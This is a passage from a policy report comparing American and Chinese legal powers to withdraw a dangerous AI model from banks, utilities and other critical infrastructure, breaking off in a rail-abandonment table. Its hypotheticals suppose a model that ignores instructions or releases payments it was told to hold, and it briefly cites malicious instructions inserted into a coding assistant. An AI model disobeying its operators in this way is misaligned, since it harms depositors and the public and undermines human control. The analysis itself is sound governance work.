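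On that view, CISA would protect the data centre but might give little attention to the model. That is reasonable if the main danger is an attack on the building, but a misaligned model can do harm even when the data centre is secure.

### What the agencies can order

A sector's lead agency can set minimum security requirements only where Congress has given it that power, because a presidential memorandum such as NSM-22 cannot by itself impose new legal duties on private companies. The American Security Project overstates the memorandum's effect when it says that NSM-22 gives each lead agency this authority.

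Pipelines and water both belonged to critical sectors when federal agencies tried to impose cybersecurity requirements on them, but the results differed. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used its statutory powers to make pipeline operators report incidents and strengthen their defences. In 2023 the EPA told states to check the cybersecurity of public water systems. Several states and water associations sued, a federal appeals court suspended the requirement, and the EPA withdrew it.

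If five American organisations in critical sectors used the same AI model and engineers discovered that it had been ignoring instructions, a different agency would have to act for each organisation.

| Customer and use | Who could act | What the agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, screening payments | Its federal regulator | Order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, immediately if waiting would probably weaken the bank or harm depositors |
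| Gas pipeline, adjusting pressure | TSA | Issue an immediate directive, if this is needed for transport security |
| City waterworks, dosing chemicals | EPA | Issue an emergency order, if contamination may endanger health and state and local authorities have not acted |
| Hospital, reading scans | Food and Drug Administration | Order the manufacturer to stop distributing the product, if it is a medical device and would probably cause serious harm |
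| Power company, balancing the grid | Secretary of Energy | Issue an emergency order, if the President has declared a grid security emergency |

The power company is the hardest case. A grid security emergency must involve an attack or a geomagnetic storm, so the Secretary could not use this authority merely because a model had made dangerous decisions on its own. The TSA might also struggle to describe such a fault as a security threat.

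Making AI a seventeenth sector would not change anything in this table, and none of the five agencies could stop the developer from selling its model to everyone else. But a good coordinator could help the agencies use their separate powers more effectively. For example, if the bank reported the fault first, CISA could warn the other four organizations that morning and bring in the agency responsible for each.

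CISA's acting director, Andersen, says in CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up* that the agency with the best relationship with a company should take charge, whatever its formal role. This might get help to the waterworks sooner, but it could also delay an order, because the agency that the waterworks trusts most may have no power to issue one.

The agencies have had trouble assessing AI risks. In 2024 GAO reviewed 17 assessments by nine agencies, covering all 16 sectors and one subsector. Every assessment identified uses of AI, but only one estimated how likely any harm was, and none measured the overall level of risk. The agencies had only 90 days and incomplete guidance. An executive order had required them to repeat the assessments annually, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

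CISA's workforce also shrank by about a third after the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), and the President proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs. The acting director then announced plans to hire more than 300 people. If CISA is short of analysts, it may have little to offer a new sector.

### The 2021 test

In the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021, Congress called for a review of the sectors. CISA responded with a four-part test, which ARI summarises. A new sector should meet all of these conditions:

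1. Its assets, systems or networks work together to serve a shared purpose for the economy, the government or the public.
2. Disrupting it would have debilitating effects on national security, economic security, or public health or safety.
3. Existing laws, policies and institutions do not adequately manage its sector-wide risks.
4. It would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation offers.

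The third and fourth conditions make the test stricter than the statutory definition. A vital industry can still fail it if an agency already manages the industry's risks or if more meetings would achieve little.

CISA proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology, such as biotechnology) under this test. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission, recommended adding space systems, noting that adversaries had already attacked them and that other sectors depended on them. But it acknowledged that the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission already regulated parts of the industry.

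NSM-22 added neither space nor the bioeconomy as a sector. Officials said that space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate one did not make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. ARI argues that AI, unlike those two, qualifies because no existing regulator covers its risks at the necessary scale, and because it faces some risks that other industries do not, such as the theft of model weights and the poisoning of training data.

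This answers the objection to the bioeconomy better than the objection to space. To show that AI is critical, ARI mainly points out that banks, hospitals, power companies and the armed forces all use it. An official could reply that AI, like space, is therefore ingrained in many sectors, and that each sector's agency should deal with its own uses.

The second condition, like the statutory definition, covers only harm from disruption, so damage a model causes while running normally would not strengthen the case for designation.

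### The 2026 proposals

ARI's proposal, published in August 2026, would include in the AI sector any organisation, facility or technology whose primary purpose is developing, training, deploying or operating AI. The sector would cover developers, specialised data centres, chip makers and the platforms that deliver models to customers. A general cloud provider would be a borderline case because AI may be only part of its business, but it may also be the only company able to cut off a model for thousands of customers at once.

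Designation would give the sector a lead agency, a place in the government's national risk plan and its own systemically important entities. It would also bring AI companies under a 2022 law on reporting serious cyber incidents. That law would help if hackers tampered with a model, but it might not apply if a model misbehaved without any intrusion, because a cyber incident has to harm an information system or the data in it.

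ARI cites a July 2025 attack to show how widely a compromised AI product can spread. The attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. A sector-wide warning system could help reach users in such a case, though each user would still have to update or remove the software.

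The American Security Project's proposal is narrower and would make AI data centres the seventeenth sector. Its aim is "continuity of compute", meaning that data centres should keep running through attacks and accidents. The group favours duplicate equipment and backup sites, some hundreds of miles away. The danger of attack is real, since Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

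Backup sites would make some emergency withdrawals easier and others harder. A hospital could move its work out of a damaged data centre more easily. But if the cloud provider's software automatically restarted a dangerous model at the backup site, an order to close one building would not stop the model. A sector devoted to continuity would need a separate plan for stopping a model everywhere.

Better coordination with the energy sector could make a shutdown safer. ARI warns that large data centres can destabilise a regional grid if they disconnect suddenly, and the American Security Project reports that some have disconnected unexpectedly from the eastern and Texas grids. Switching off a 500-megawatt AI data centre in a few seconds could also destabilise the grid. An agency with contacts at both the data centre and the grid operator could arrange to reduce the load gradually. Neither organisation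 makes this argument, but it is a good reason to think sector status could help with a shutdown.

### Reactions and objections

Former officials mostly expect some form of designation. Johnson quotes Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, who thinks the government will one day treat frontier models as critical infrastructure, in either a new sector or an existing one. He also predicts a bureaucratic fight over which agency would lead. ARI wants CISA to lead, but the Commerce and Treasury departments have been more prominent in the Trump administration's AI policy.

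Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects OpenAI, Anthropic and data centre operators to be designated eventually, but he doubts that the government can simply add a sector and tell it to work like the others, because the existing 16 work so differently from one another. *Load-Bearing*, which Kolasky wrote with Pendleton and other colleagues, compares AI with the internet connections that utilities began installing in the 1990s. The utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. If AI follows that pattern, infrastructure companies will depend on it before the agencies have agreed on who should lead.

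Other critics object to designation itself. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that industry groups have spent months seeking a designation that would expand information sharing between AI companies and law enforcement. Unnamed sources told Boguslaw that the main effect would be more surveillance of people who criticise AI. The American Prospect, which published the article, also describes an Anthropic job advertisement that lists activism among the threats an employee would investigate.

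The advertisement shows that at least one developer already monitors activism without any designation. An official channel between developers and the FBI could make surveillance easier, but the advertisement does not show that designation would increase it. More surveillance would matter for withdrawal if it discouraged employees or outsiders from reporting dangerous behaviour.

Boguslaw also says that the industry hopes for more funding, which both proposals could lead to. ARI wants federal research grants for AI security. American Security Project says that AI infrastructure needs at least $500 billion more than current projections by 2030, but doesn't specify how much should come from taxpayers. But ARI also asks for enforceable security standards, which would impose costs on the companies that Boguslaw expects to benefit.

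The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, argues that the framework is too vague to use for regulating AI because the government can already classify almost anything as critical infrastructure. This vagueness would be a serious problem if designation carried strict duties. It does less harm while designation mostly brings help, but CISA still can't use such a broad label to decide which companies to contact first.

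### What the administration and Congress have done

Industry groups were still seeking the designation when Boguslaw's article appeared on 20 November 2026. By then the administration had taken several steps that bring AI developers and infrastructure companies closer together without the designation.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their release to "trusted partners", which include critical infrastructure companies.

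The order designates individual models, so officials would know exactly which ones to stop in a withdrawal. But developers take part voluntarily, so the government cannot use this process to block a release. The test could also miss a misaligned model with modest hacking skills, because it measures what a model can do to computer systems.

In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws and help organisations fix them, according to S&P Global (2026). Starks's *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in September Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, described plans to build AI into critical infrastructure for cyber defence and told chief executives to monitor their AI agents. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to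 Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), released in late November, announces a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems.

These programmes may prevent many attacks, but they also give infrastructure companies more to lose if they have to stop using a model. A power company that relied on AI to find intruders would be more exposed to hackers once it switched the model off.

A House subcommittee held a hearing on 4 June 2026 about how frontier models and AI agents are changing infrastructure security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, submitted *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D.* (Guariglia, 2026) at the hearing. Two months later, ARI was still asking Congress to authorise security baselines for AI infrastructure.

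### Bank regulators and cloud providers

American bank regulators can already examine cloud providers without designating them. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets regulators examine and regulate certain work that a bank pays another company to do, as if the bank did it on its own premises. The Act covers bookkeeping, statistical and similar functions, which probably include screening payments with AI. Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon cloud site in Virginia in 2019.

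The Act also requires a bank to tell its regulator about a service contract within 30 days. A separate rule requires service providers to warn their bank customers as soon as possible about a computer security incident that is likely to disrupt services for four hours or more. Banks then have up to 36 hours to report a serious incident to their regulator. Like the reporting law for critical infrastructure, the rule fits an outage or a break-in better than a model that runs normally but leads to bad decisions.

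If an Ohio bank kept using a dangerous model, its regulator could issue a temporary cease-and-desist order, which takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. The bank would have ten days to challenge the order in court. It is less clear whether a regulator could order the cloud provider to stop supplying the model to every bank. The Bank Service Company Act lets regulators issue orders needed to carry out its purposes, but Congress wrote it with cheque sorting and interest calculations in mind.

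Some politicians have proposed a more formal status for cloud providers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, designate "financial market utilities". These are systems that transfer, clear or settle transactions among financial institutions. The Council designated eight in 2012, including the main American clearing houses. In 2019 two Democratic members of Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, asked it to consider designating the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but it did not designate them.

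The legal definition fits cloud providers poorly because they rent computers to clearing houses but do not clear transactions themselves, so Congress would probably have to amend the Act first. The Council can also designate large financial companies that are not banks, but only if at least 85% of their revenue or assets comes from financial activities, which rules out Amazon.

If Congress extended utility status to cloud providers, the Federal Reserve could move quickly against a dangerous model, because it can take emergency action against a designated utility that poses an imminent risk of substantial harm to the financial system. But a utility must normally give 60 days' notice before any change that could materially affect the risks it presents, so a cloud provider that wanted to drop a widely used model might have to wait two months.

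In an emergency, the Act lets the utility make the change first and notify its regulator within 24 hours, provided the change is necessary for the utility to keep providing its services safely. A cloud provider could argue that removing one model keeps the rest of its service safe. An AI developer with only one model would find that harder to argue, because withdrawing the model would end the service.

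### The Defense Production Act and other emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put government needs ahead of a company's other business. Its definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, and the government can use the Act on an AI developer without first designating the developer as critical infrastructure. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done repeatedly. ARI wants the AI sector's lead agency to help coordinate the use of these powers.

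The Act's most familiar tool is the priority order, which a company must normally accept and fill before other orders. Priority orders can cover services as well as goods, so the government could probably require a developer to supply a model to the Navy before supplying its commercial customers. In an emergency, the company may have as little as six hours to accept or reject the order. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can face a fine or up to a year in prison.

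A priority order could therefore hinder a developer from withdrawing a dangerous model. If a developer announced on Monday that it would retire such a model on Friday, and the Navy used that model to plan supplies, the government could order the developer to keep serving the Navy. The regulations let a company reject an order for a service it does not perform. A developer that had already switched the model off could rely on that exception, but one that had given four days' notice would have a weaker case.

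The Act also lets the government control how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop producing something or prohibit the use of a particular service. The regulations reserve these orders mainly for shortages and other supply problems, so if the government used one to stop the use of an AI model that was dangerous but not scarce, a court might well reject it.

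The Act protects companies from damages claims for what they do to comply with an order. It also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in his 2023 executive order to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans and safety tests. President Trump later revoked the executive order.

Other laws are better suited to restricting AI, though mainly foreign AI. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block transactions with foreign companies after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. In 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on the act to ban sales of software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The department could try to do the same to a Chinese developer's AI service, but it could not use those rules to address a purely domestic fault in a Californian one. The government can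 use its buying power against an American company, as it did when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. That decision was in litigation when Axios published *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).

The broadest power to shut down private networks, section 706 of the Communications Act, dates from the Second World War. It lets the President close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or threat of war. The law does not mention data centres, and lawyers disagree about how much of the internet it covers. Even on a broad reading, the President could use it against a misaligned model in peacetime only if the model's behaviour amounted to a threat of war.

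## China: state control through critical information infrastructure rules

The Chinese government can restrict networks without a threat of war. Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular region to protect national security or public order. Restricting a whole region's communications would be a crude way to stop one AI model. The rules on critical information infrastructure are more precise, because they let authorities control what operators of important systems buy and sometimes order them to stop using a product.

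### How a system becomes critical

China adopted the Cybersecurity Law in 2016 and amended it for the first time in October 2025. The amendments took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Article 33, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), covers important systems in fields such as telecommunications, energy, transport, water, finance and government services. It also covers any other system whose damage, loss of function or data leakage could severely endanger national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)

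The law left the details to the State Council, which issued them in 2021. Until then, companies had no clear way to know whether the strictest rules would apply to them, as *After 5 Years, China’s Cybersecurity Rules for Critical Infrastructure Come Into Focus* (2021) pointed out. It was published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

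The 2021 regulations, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) gives in English, require each sector's ministry or regulator to identify the sector's critical systems. This "protection work department" first writes rules for its sector. It must mainly consider how important a system is to the sector's core work, how much harm its failure or a data leak would do, and how other sectors would be affected. It then applies the rules, notifies the operators and informs the Ministry of Public Security. The regulations set no numerical thresholds and do not mention a right to object before designation, which EU and UK suppliers have. If a system changes substantially, the operator must report the change, and the department has three months to decide whether the system is still critical.

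Suppose a Shanghai bank's payment system is designated as critical information infrastructure. As the operator, the bank receives the notice and the duties. It screens payments with a Hangzhou developer's model, which it accesses through a Chinese cloud provider. The model may be part of a critical system even though nobody has notified its developer. The cloud platform could also be critical in its own right, because the definition includes information services.

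Mok (2021), in *Key Points Arising from China's Regulations on CII Protection*, reports that authorities treat the list of critical systems and their operators as confidential, so outsiders usually cannot find out who is on it. A bank that has never seen the list cannot treat a cloud provider's place on it as an endorsement. But a developer that discovers a dangerous fault may not know which of its customers run critical systems, so it might not know whom to call first.

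### What operators must do

Operators must have a dedicated security team, check the backgrounds of its key staff, and assess their systems at least once a year. They must also back up important systems and databases, write emergency plans, and rehearse them. These duties would help the Shanghai bank cope without its model if it rehearsed for that, but the rules do not require it to.

The regulations require operators to report major incidents and major threats to both their department and the police. Further measures have applied since 1 November 2025, according to ThreatCluster's *China Implements New Cybersecurity Regulations in 2026*. They give operators of critical infrastructure at most one hour to report a serious incident, while American banks have up to 36 hours. The measures cover harm from software defects as well as from attacks, so a model that released payments it was told to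 hold could qualify as an incident even if nobody had broken into the bank.

Personal information and important data that an operator collects in mainland China must stay there, unless the operator has a real business need to send them abroad and passes a security assessment. If the payment records contained such data, the Shanghai bank could not switch overnight to a model hosted in California. In an emergency, it would have to find a domestic replacement.

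When an operator buys a network product or service that may affect national security, the purchase must go through a security review. The list of covered products includes cloud computing but not AI models, though it ends with a general category for other important products and services. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners thinks that AI services with important security implications may fall within it.

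An operator that uses a product without a required review, or after the product has failed one, must stop using it by a deadline. The law does not specify how long the operator has, so the deadline could be very short. The operator must also pay a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. If the Shanghai bank had paid 5 million yuan for its model, the fine would be between 5 million and 50 million yuan, or up to about $7 million.

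Other penalties encourage operators to keep systems running. Article 35 requires critical infrastructure to support "stable and continuous operations". Since January 2026, an operator has faced a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan if it fails to meet its security duties and a system loses its main functions as a result. Each manager responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan. An orderly shutdown of a dangerous model would not normally breach those duties, but a manager who was unsure whether the payment system would work without the model might prefer to wait for an order to shut it down.

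### Does an operator need permission to end a service?

Under Article 21 of the 2021 regulations, an operator that merges, splits or dissolves must promptly report this to its department and then handle the critical infrastructure as the department requires. If it does not, it receives a warning and an order to comply. If it still refuses, or if its failure harms cybersecurity, it can be fined 100,000 to 1 million yuan.

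This gives the state considerable control over infrastructure when a company disappears. If the Shanghai bank dissolved, its regulator could presumably tell it to keep the payment system running until another bank took over. But the article only requires the bank to report the change and follow the regulator's instructions afterwards. The bank does not need approval first, as some Western utilities do before they discontinue a service. The article also covers only changes to the company itself, so it would not apply if a healthy bank switched off its fraud model. The bank might have to report that as a substantial change to the system, but the regulations would not make it wait for an answer.

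Suppliers face different limits. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law bars providers of network products and services from stopping security maintenance, such as issuing patches, before the end of the agreed or prescribed period. It does not expressly require them to keep a dangerous product available. A developer that withdrew a dangerous model would therefore have a reasonable defence, though a customer with time left on its contract might dispute it.

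The rules on security reviews come closer to a duty to keep supplying. Under the Cybersecurity Review Measures (translated by Creemers and Webster, 2022), an operator whose purchase needs a review must make its supplier promise not to cut off the product or necessary technical support "without reasonable grounds", which the measures do not define. Evidence that a model was ignoring instructions would probably justify withdrawing it. An American developer that withdrew its model because the US government told it to would have a weaker case, since reviewers are supposed to look for the risk that politics or trade disputes will interrupt supply.

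### The Micron decision

The best-documented use of these rules to remove a supplier involves Micron, an American memory chip maker. On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, announced a security review of all products Micron sold in China. The announcement cited the supply chain of critical information infrastructure but did not describe any fault.

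An ordinary review begins when an operator reports a planned purchase. The review office has ten working days to decide whether to investigate, then 30 working days to reach a preliminary conclusion, which it can extend by 15 in complex cases. Participating ministries and agencies have another 15 working days to comment. If they disagree, the review enters a special procedure, which can add 90 working days or more and needs approval from a Communist Party commission. A disputed review could take well over seven months.

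A review usually covers one operator and one purchase, but Micron's did not. DigiChina (2023) suggested that the office might have combined several filings or devised a new kind of review. Another possible explanation is Article 16 of the measures, which lets the participating agencies start a review themselves, with the Party commission's approval, if they believe a product could affect national security. The CAC did not announce which route it had used.

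The result came on 21 May, after about seven weeks. The CAC said that Micron's products had serious security problems and that operators of critical infrastructure should stop buying them (Yang, 2023, *China warns against Micron's cybersecurity risks*). Reuters noted in *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases* that the ban could reach sectors from telecoms to transport and finance. It did not cover phone makers or other customers outside critical infrastructure, and the announcement did not tell operators to remove the Micron chips they already had.

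The state-run newspaper Global Times, in *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned* (2023), presented the decision as an individual case that would not affect China's openness to foreign business. Hong Yanqing, a Chinese law professor quoted by DigiChina, pointed to the shock that American export controls had caused in the chip supply chain. Many foreign observers saw the decision as retaliation for those controls. Micron stood by the security of its products, but no technical finding was published, so outsiders could not check who was right.

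Micron's server business in China never recovered from the decision. More than two years later, Reuters' *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban* (2025) reported that the company planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres there. It would keep selling to carmakers and phone makers in China, and to two Chinese companies with large data centres abroad, one of them Lenovo. Mainland China still accounted for $3.4 billion, or 12%, of Micron's revenue in its last business year. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea gained from its absence, as did the Chinese chip makers YMTC and CXMT.

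Micron may also have lost business from companies that the CAC did not address. Because the list of critical systems is confidential, data centre companies that were unsure of their status, or hoped to win customers with critical systems, had a good reason to avoid Micron altogether. This is an inference, and American export controls and Chinese support for local chip makers may also have contributed to the losses.

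Memory chips are also much easier to phase out than an AI model that has become dangerous. An operator could keep its Micron chips until they wore out and then buy Samsung's. But a ban on new purchases would do little about a faulty model already screening payments at a bank in Shanghai. Authorities would have to order the bank to stop using it.

### Orders to drop foreign technology in 2025 and 2026

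Later instructions went further than a ban on purchases. In November 2025, two unnamed sources told Reuters that the government had issued guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. LexisNexis' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* reports that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Authorities would decide case by case on projects further along.

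*Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, describes a broader order requiring all state-funded data centres to stop using or buying foreign AI chips. FDD interprets the order as a step towards removing every foreign component from China's technology. Details obtained by Reuters suggest a more cautious policy. Officials demanded the removal of chips from data centres that were still mostly empty, but wanted to consider the cost before removing them from those that were nearly finished. They would have the same reason to hesitate before removing an AI model that hundreds of banks had already installed.

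In January 2026, authorities told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms. Aaj News' *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026), a Reuters story, names VMware, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point among them. Reuters could not establish how many companies had received the instruction. According to The Edge Singapore, Bloomberg saw a written directive that told organisations to identify any listed products they used and replace them with Chinese ones by the first half of 2026. The stated worry was that the software could send sensitive data abroad.

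The published accounts do not identify the legal basis for either instruction, so it is unclear whether the critical infrastructure rules played any part. The cases show that Chinese authorities will order companies to remove technology they already use. Companies had up to five and a half months to replace their security software, much longer than an emergency withdrawal would allow. None of these orders concerned an AI model, and all of them targeted foreign technology.

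### Controls on cloud services and generative AI

China has separate rules for cloud platforms that serve government bodies or critical infrastructure. Under the *Measures for Security Assessment of Cloud Computing Services* (2019), the provider applies for an assessment that covers its supply chain, its ability to keep operating, and how easily customers could move their data elsewhere. Approval lasts three years. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can revoke it if the platform no longer meets the requirements, which would put pressure on banks and other sensitive customers to leave.

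The same measures could slow a provider's voluntary withdrawal. A provider must give its customers and the authorities at least six months' notice before it stops offering an assessed platform, and it must help the customers move. The rule refers to the platform, so a provider could probably drop one AI model without that notice. A company whose platform offers only one model might not have that option. The measures contain no express exception for a dangerous service.

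The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) govern AI services that the public can use. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, developers also file their models with the CAC before launch, and applications built on a filed model must display its name and filing number. If a filed model turned out to be dangerous, officials could trace the applications that depend on it by searching for its number. The EU's contract registers may not allow this.

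When a service produces illegal content, its provider must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. Yet Article 13 of the same measures requires providers to offer "safe, stable and continuous" service. A developer could argue that it had to stop a service that was no longer safe, while a regulator that wanted the service to continue could cite the words "stable and continuous".

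These measures would give officials little help with the Shanghai bank's fraud model. They exclude AI that an organisation develops or uses without offering it to the public, and the bank's customers never use the model themselves. Officials would have to rely on the Cybersecurity Law or on the bank's financial regulator.

The CAC often removes AI products. During the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025, it reported action against more than 3,500 AI apps, agents and other products, including tools that altered faces or cloned voices without consent. Most were presumably small, and no hospital or power company would have depended on them to operate.

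### State ownership

The government can also act as an owner. It controls the country's largest banks, as well as China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, which all run large cloud businesses. If one of these banks used a model on China Telecom's cloud, the government could ask executives at both companies to stop using it, without issuing a formal order. Neither company would be likely to sue the other over the interruption.

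Some private companies have a small state shareholder. In 2021 a company backed by state investors, including a fund linked to the CAC, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. That director can be outvoted, but can learn early about a problem with a model and tell the board what the government would prefer. Outside analysts often treat these stakes, known as "golden shares", as a means of control, although the public record rarely shows how the appointed directors use their positions.

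Ownership gives the government the same influence over keeping a model running as over removing it. An official who can ask China Telecom to remove a model can also ask it to delay the removal until after an important political meeting, and customers might never hear about either request.

### Would Beijing order a rapid withdrawal?

Suppose 60 Chinese banks use the Hangzhou developer's model, and one morning the Shanghai bank discovers that the model has been releasing payments it was told to hold. The bank reports this within the hour. Officials could then use Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law to summon the developer's chief executive, whose company would have to "eliminate hidden dangers" in its network. Article 57 also requires authorities to make network operators contain the harm from an incident. By the afternoon, the financial regulator could have told all 60 banks to screen payments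 another way. Neither article mentions AI models, but few companies would dispute the wording during an incident.

People who expect China to withdraw a dangerous model quickly can point to this concentration of authority. The regulator does not have to build a case against each bank separately, as EU supervisors might. The CAC has already acted quickly against one large Chinese business, the ride-hailing company DiDi. In July 2021, two days after DiDi sold shares in New York, the CAC announced a security review and stopped the company from registering new users. Two days later, it ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app. The review led to an investigation and a fine of about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), DigiChina reports.

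The DiDi case is the strongest evidence for this view because the target was domestic and popular. But the CAC let people who already had the app keep ordering cars, and everyone else could use a competitor or a taxi. Stopping a fraud model at 60 banks would be much more disruptive.

On the opposite view, officials would be reluctant to give the order because the state has invested so much in AI. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government is drafting a five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres, with 80% of the technology made in China. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and 90% by 2030. An official judged on such a target may look for reasons to keep a model in use, or at least to call its fault minor.

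The amended Cybersecurity Law gives some support to each view. Its new Article 20 commits the state to promoting AI and building computing infrastructure, and also to strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, Article 20 followed calls from lawmakers, local governments and members of the public for the law to support AI innovation and prevent its risks. Article 20 does not specify which aim should come first when a useful model becomes dangerous.

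The removals so far suggest that the decision would depend heavily on whose model it was. Chinese authorities have acted against foreign suppliers when doing so also helped domestic industry, and against small Chinese AI products that few organisations relied on. Withdrawing a leading Chinese model from state-owned banks would embarrass a favoured developer and disrupt the government's own companies. Fast legal powers would help only if senior officials accepted that embarrassment and disruption. Those officials would also first have to hear about the fault from subordinates who might prefer not to report it.

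The push for domestic technology may also make the decision harder over time. If the 60 banks can use only Chinese models running on Chinese chips, they have fewer alternatives when one model fails.

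## Duties to keep serving in utilities and telecommunications

A utility's obligation to serve is its legal duty to supply customers in its area on reasonable terms. A regulated company must also get permission, called discontinuance approval, before it ends a service, so it can't escape the obligation by closing down. An American telephone company, for example, needs permission to stop serving a single town, while Chinese operators of critical systems must report that they are dissolving and then follow instructions. Requiring permission is the strongest legal way to keep a provider from abandoning an important service. Neither the obligation to serve nor discontinuance approval applies to AI developers today, though some scholars want to regulate AI with tools from utility law.

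### Section 214 of the Communications Act

Congress added the telephone rule to section 214 in 1943. Under the U.S. Code's *Extension of lines or discontinuance of service*, a carrier may not "discontinue, reduce, or impair" service to a community until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) certifies that the change will not harm the present or future "public convenience and necessity". The FCC can refuse, approve part of the request or attach conditions. If a carrier cuts service without approval, a court can stop it at the request of the federal government, a state or "any party in interest", which could include a customer.

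The FCC weighs five factors when deciding whether a carrier may discontinue a service: the cost to the carrier of continuing, the need for the service in general, the need for the particular facilities, any higher price for alternatives, and whether adequate alternatives exist (Federal Register, 2026). Danger from the service is not one of the five, although the "public convenience and necessity" standard is broad enough for the FCC to consider it.

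According to the FCC's *Discontinuance of Telecommunications and/or Interconnected VoIP Service*, a carrier that wants to discontinue service must first notify its customers in writing, even if it is bankrupt. It then files an application, and the FCC publishes a notice of it. If the carrier lacks market power, customers have 15 days from that notice to object, and the application is approved automatically on the 31st day unless the FCC intervenes. "Dominant" carriers, mostly the old local monopolies, traditionally had to wait 60 days.

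In March 2025 FCC staff waived some of the filing requirements, and in July the FCC proposed making the relief permanent. *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026), which the FCC adopted in March 2026, went further by extending the 31-day period to every domestic carrier and letting carriers close old copper-wire services to new customers without applying. It also overrides state and local rules that conflict with the federal procedure. When the rules appeared in April, the FCC delayed several of them indefinitely, including the 31-day period for dominant carriers.

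Some protections remain. A carrier replacing an old telephone service with a newer technology gets automatic approval only if it certifies that a suitable replacement is available at every location. A carrier closing a connection that may carry emergency calls must give the emergency services a contact at least 90 days beforehand.

The FCC rarely refuses applications to discontinue service. Since 2013 it has received about 12 a year from dominant carriers, and only about 10% drew objections. It removed three applications from the fast track but later approved all three. Yet Carr (2026) reports in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that one provider has been spending about $6 billion a year to maintain copper lines for a shrinking number of customers. Carriers may not have applied where they expected difficulty getting approval. The FCC also blames state and local rules for keeping old networks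 running.

The emergency rule suits an outage caused by a hurricane better than the withdrawal of a dangerous product. It covers a loss of service caused by conditions beyond the carrier's control that the carrier cannot repair within a reasonable time, which the FCC sets at no more than 60 days. The carrier can file for permission up to 65 days after the event, when the service may already have been down for two months. Permission lasts 60 days from the filing, unless the FCC objects by the 15th day.

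A carrier that switched off a working service because it was dangerous would probably not meet that definition. It would have to rely on a broader sentence in section 214 that lets the FCC authorise an emergency discontinuance "upon appropriate request". The FCC could agree the same day, but the law does not require it to answer that quickly.

### Railways and natural gas

American railways have needed permission to abandon lines since 1920. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), and later the Surface Transportation Board, had to decide whether "public convenience and necessity" required or permitted a closure. GAO's *Rail Abandonments* (1987) explains that, in practice, the ICC weighed the railway's losses against the hardship for towns and businesses that shipped freight. From the late 1940s through the 1960s, trucks took much of that freight, but the ICC generally made railways keep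 their unprofitable branch lines.

Congress sped up the procedure in 1976 and again in the Staggers Rail Act of 1980, without changing the test. *Impact of Staggers Rail Act on the Branchline Abandonment Process* (Klindworth, 1983) compares applications filed in the two years before the 1980 Act with those filed in the two years after. It leaves out Conrail, a railway Congress had created from bankrupt companies and later given its own fast procedure.

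| | Before the 1980 Act | After the 1980 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 238 | 233 |
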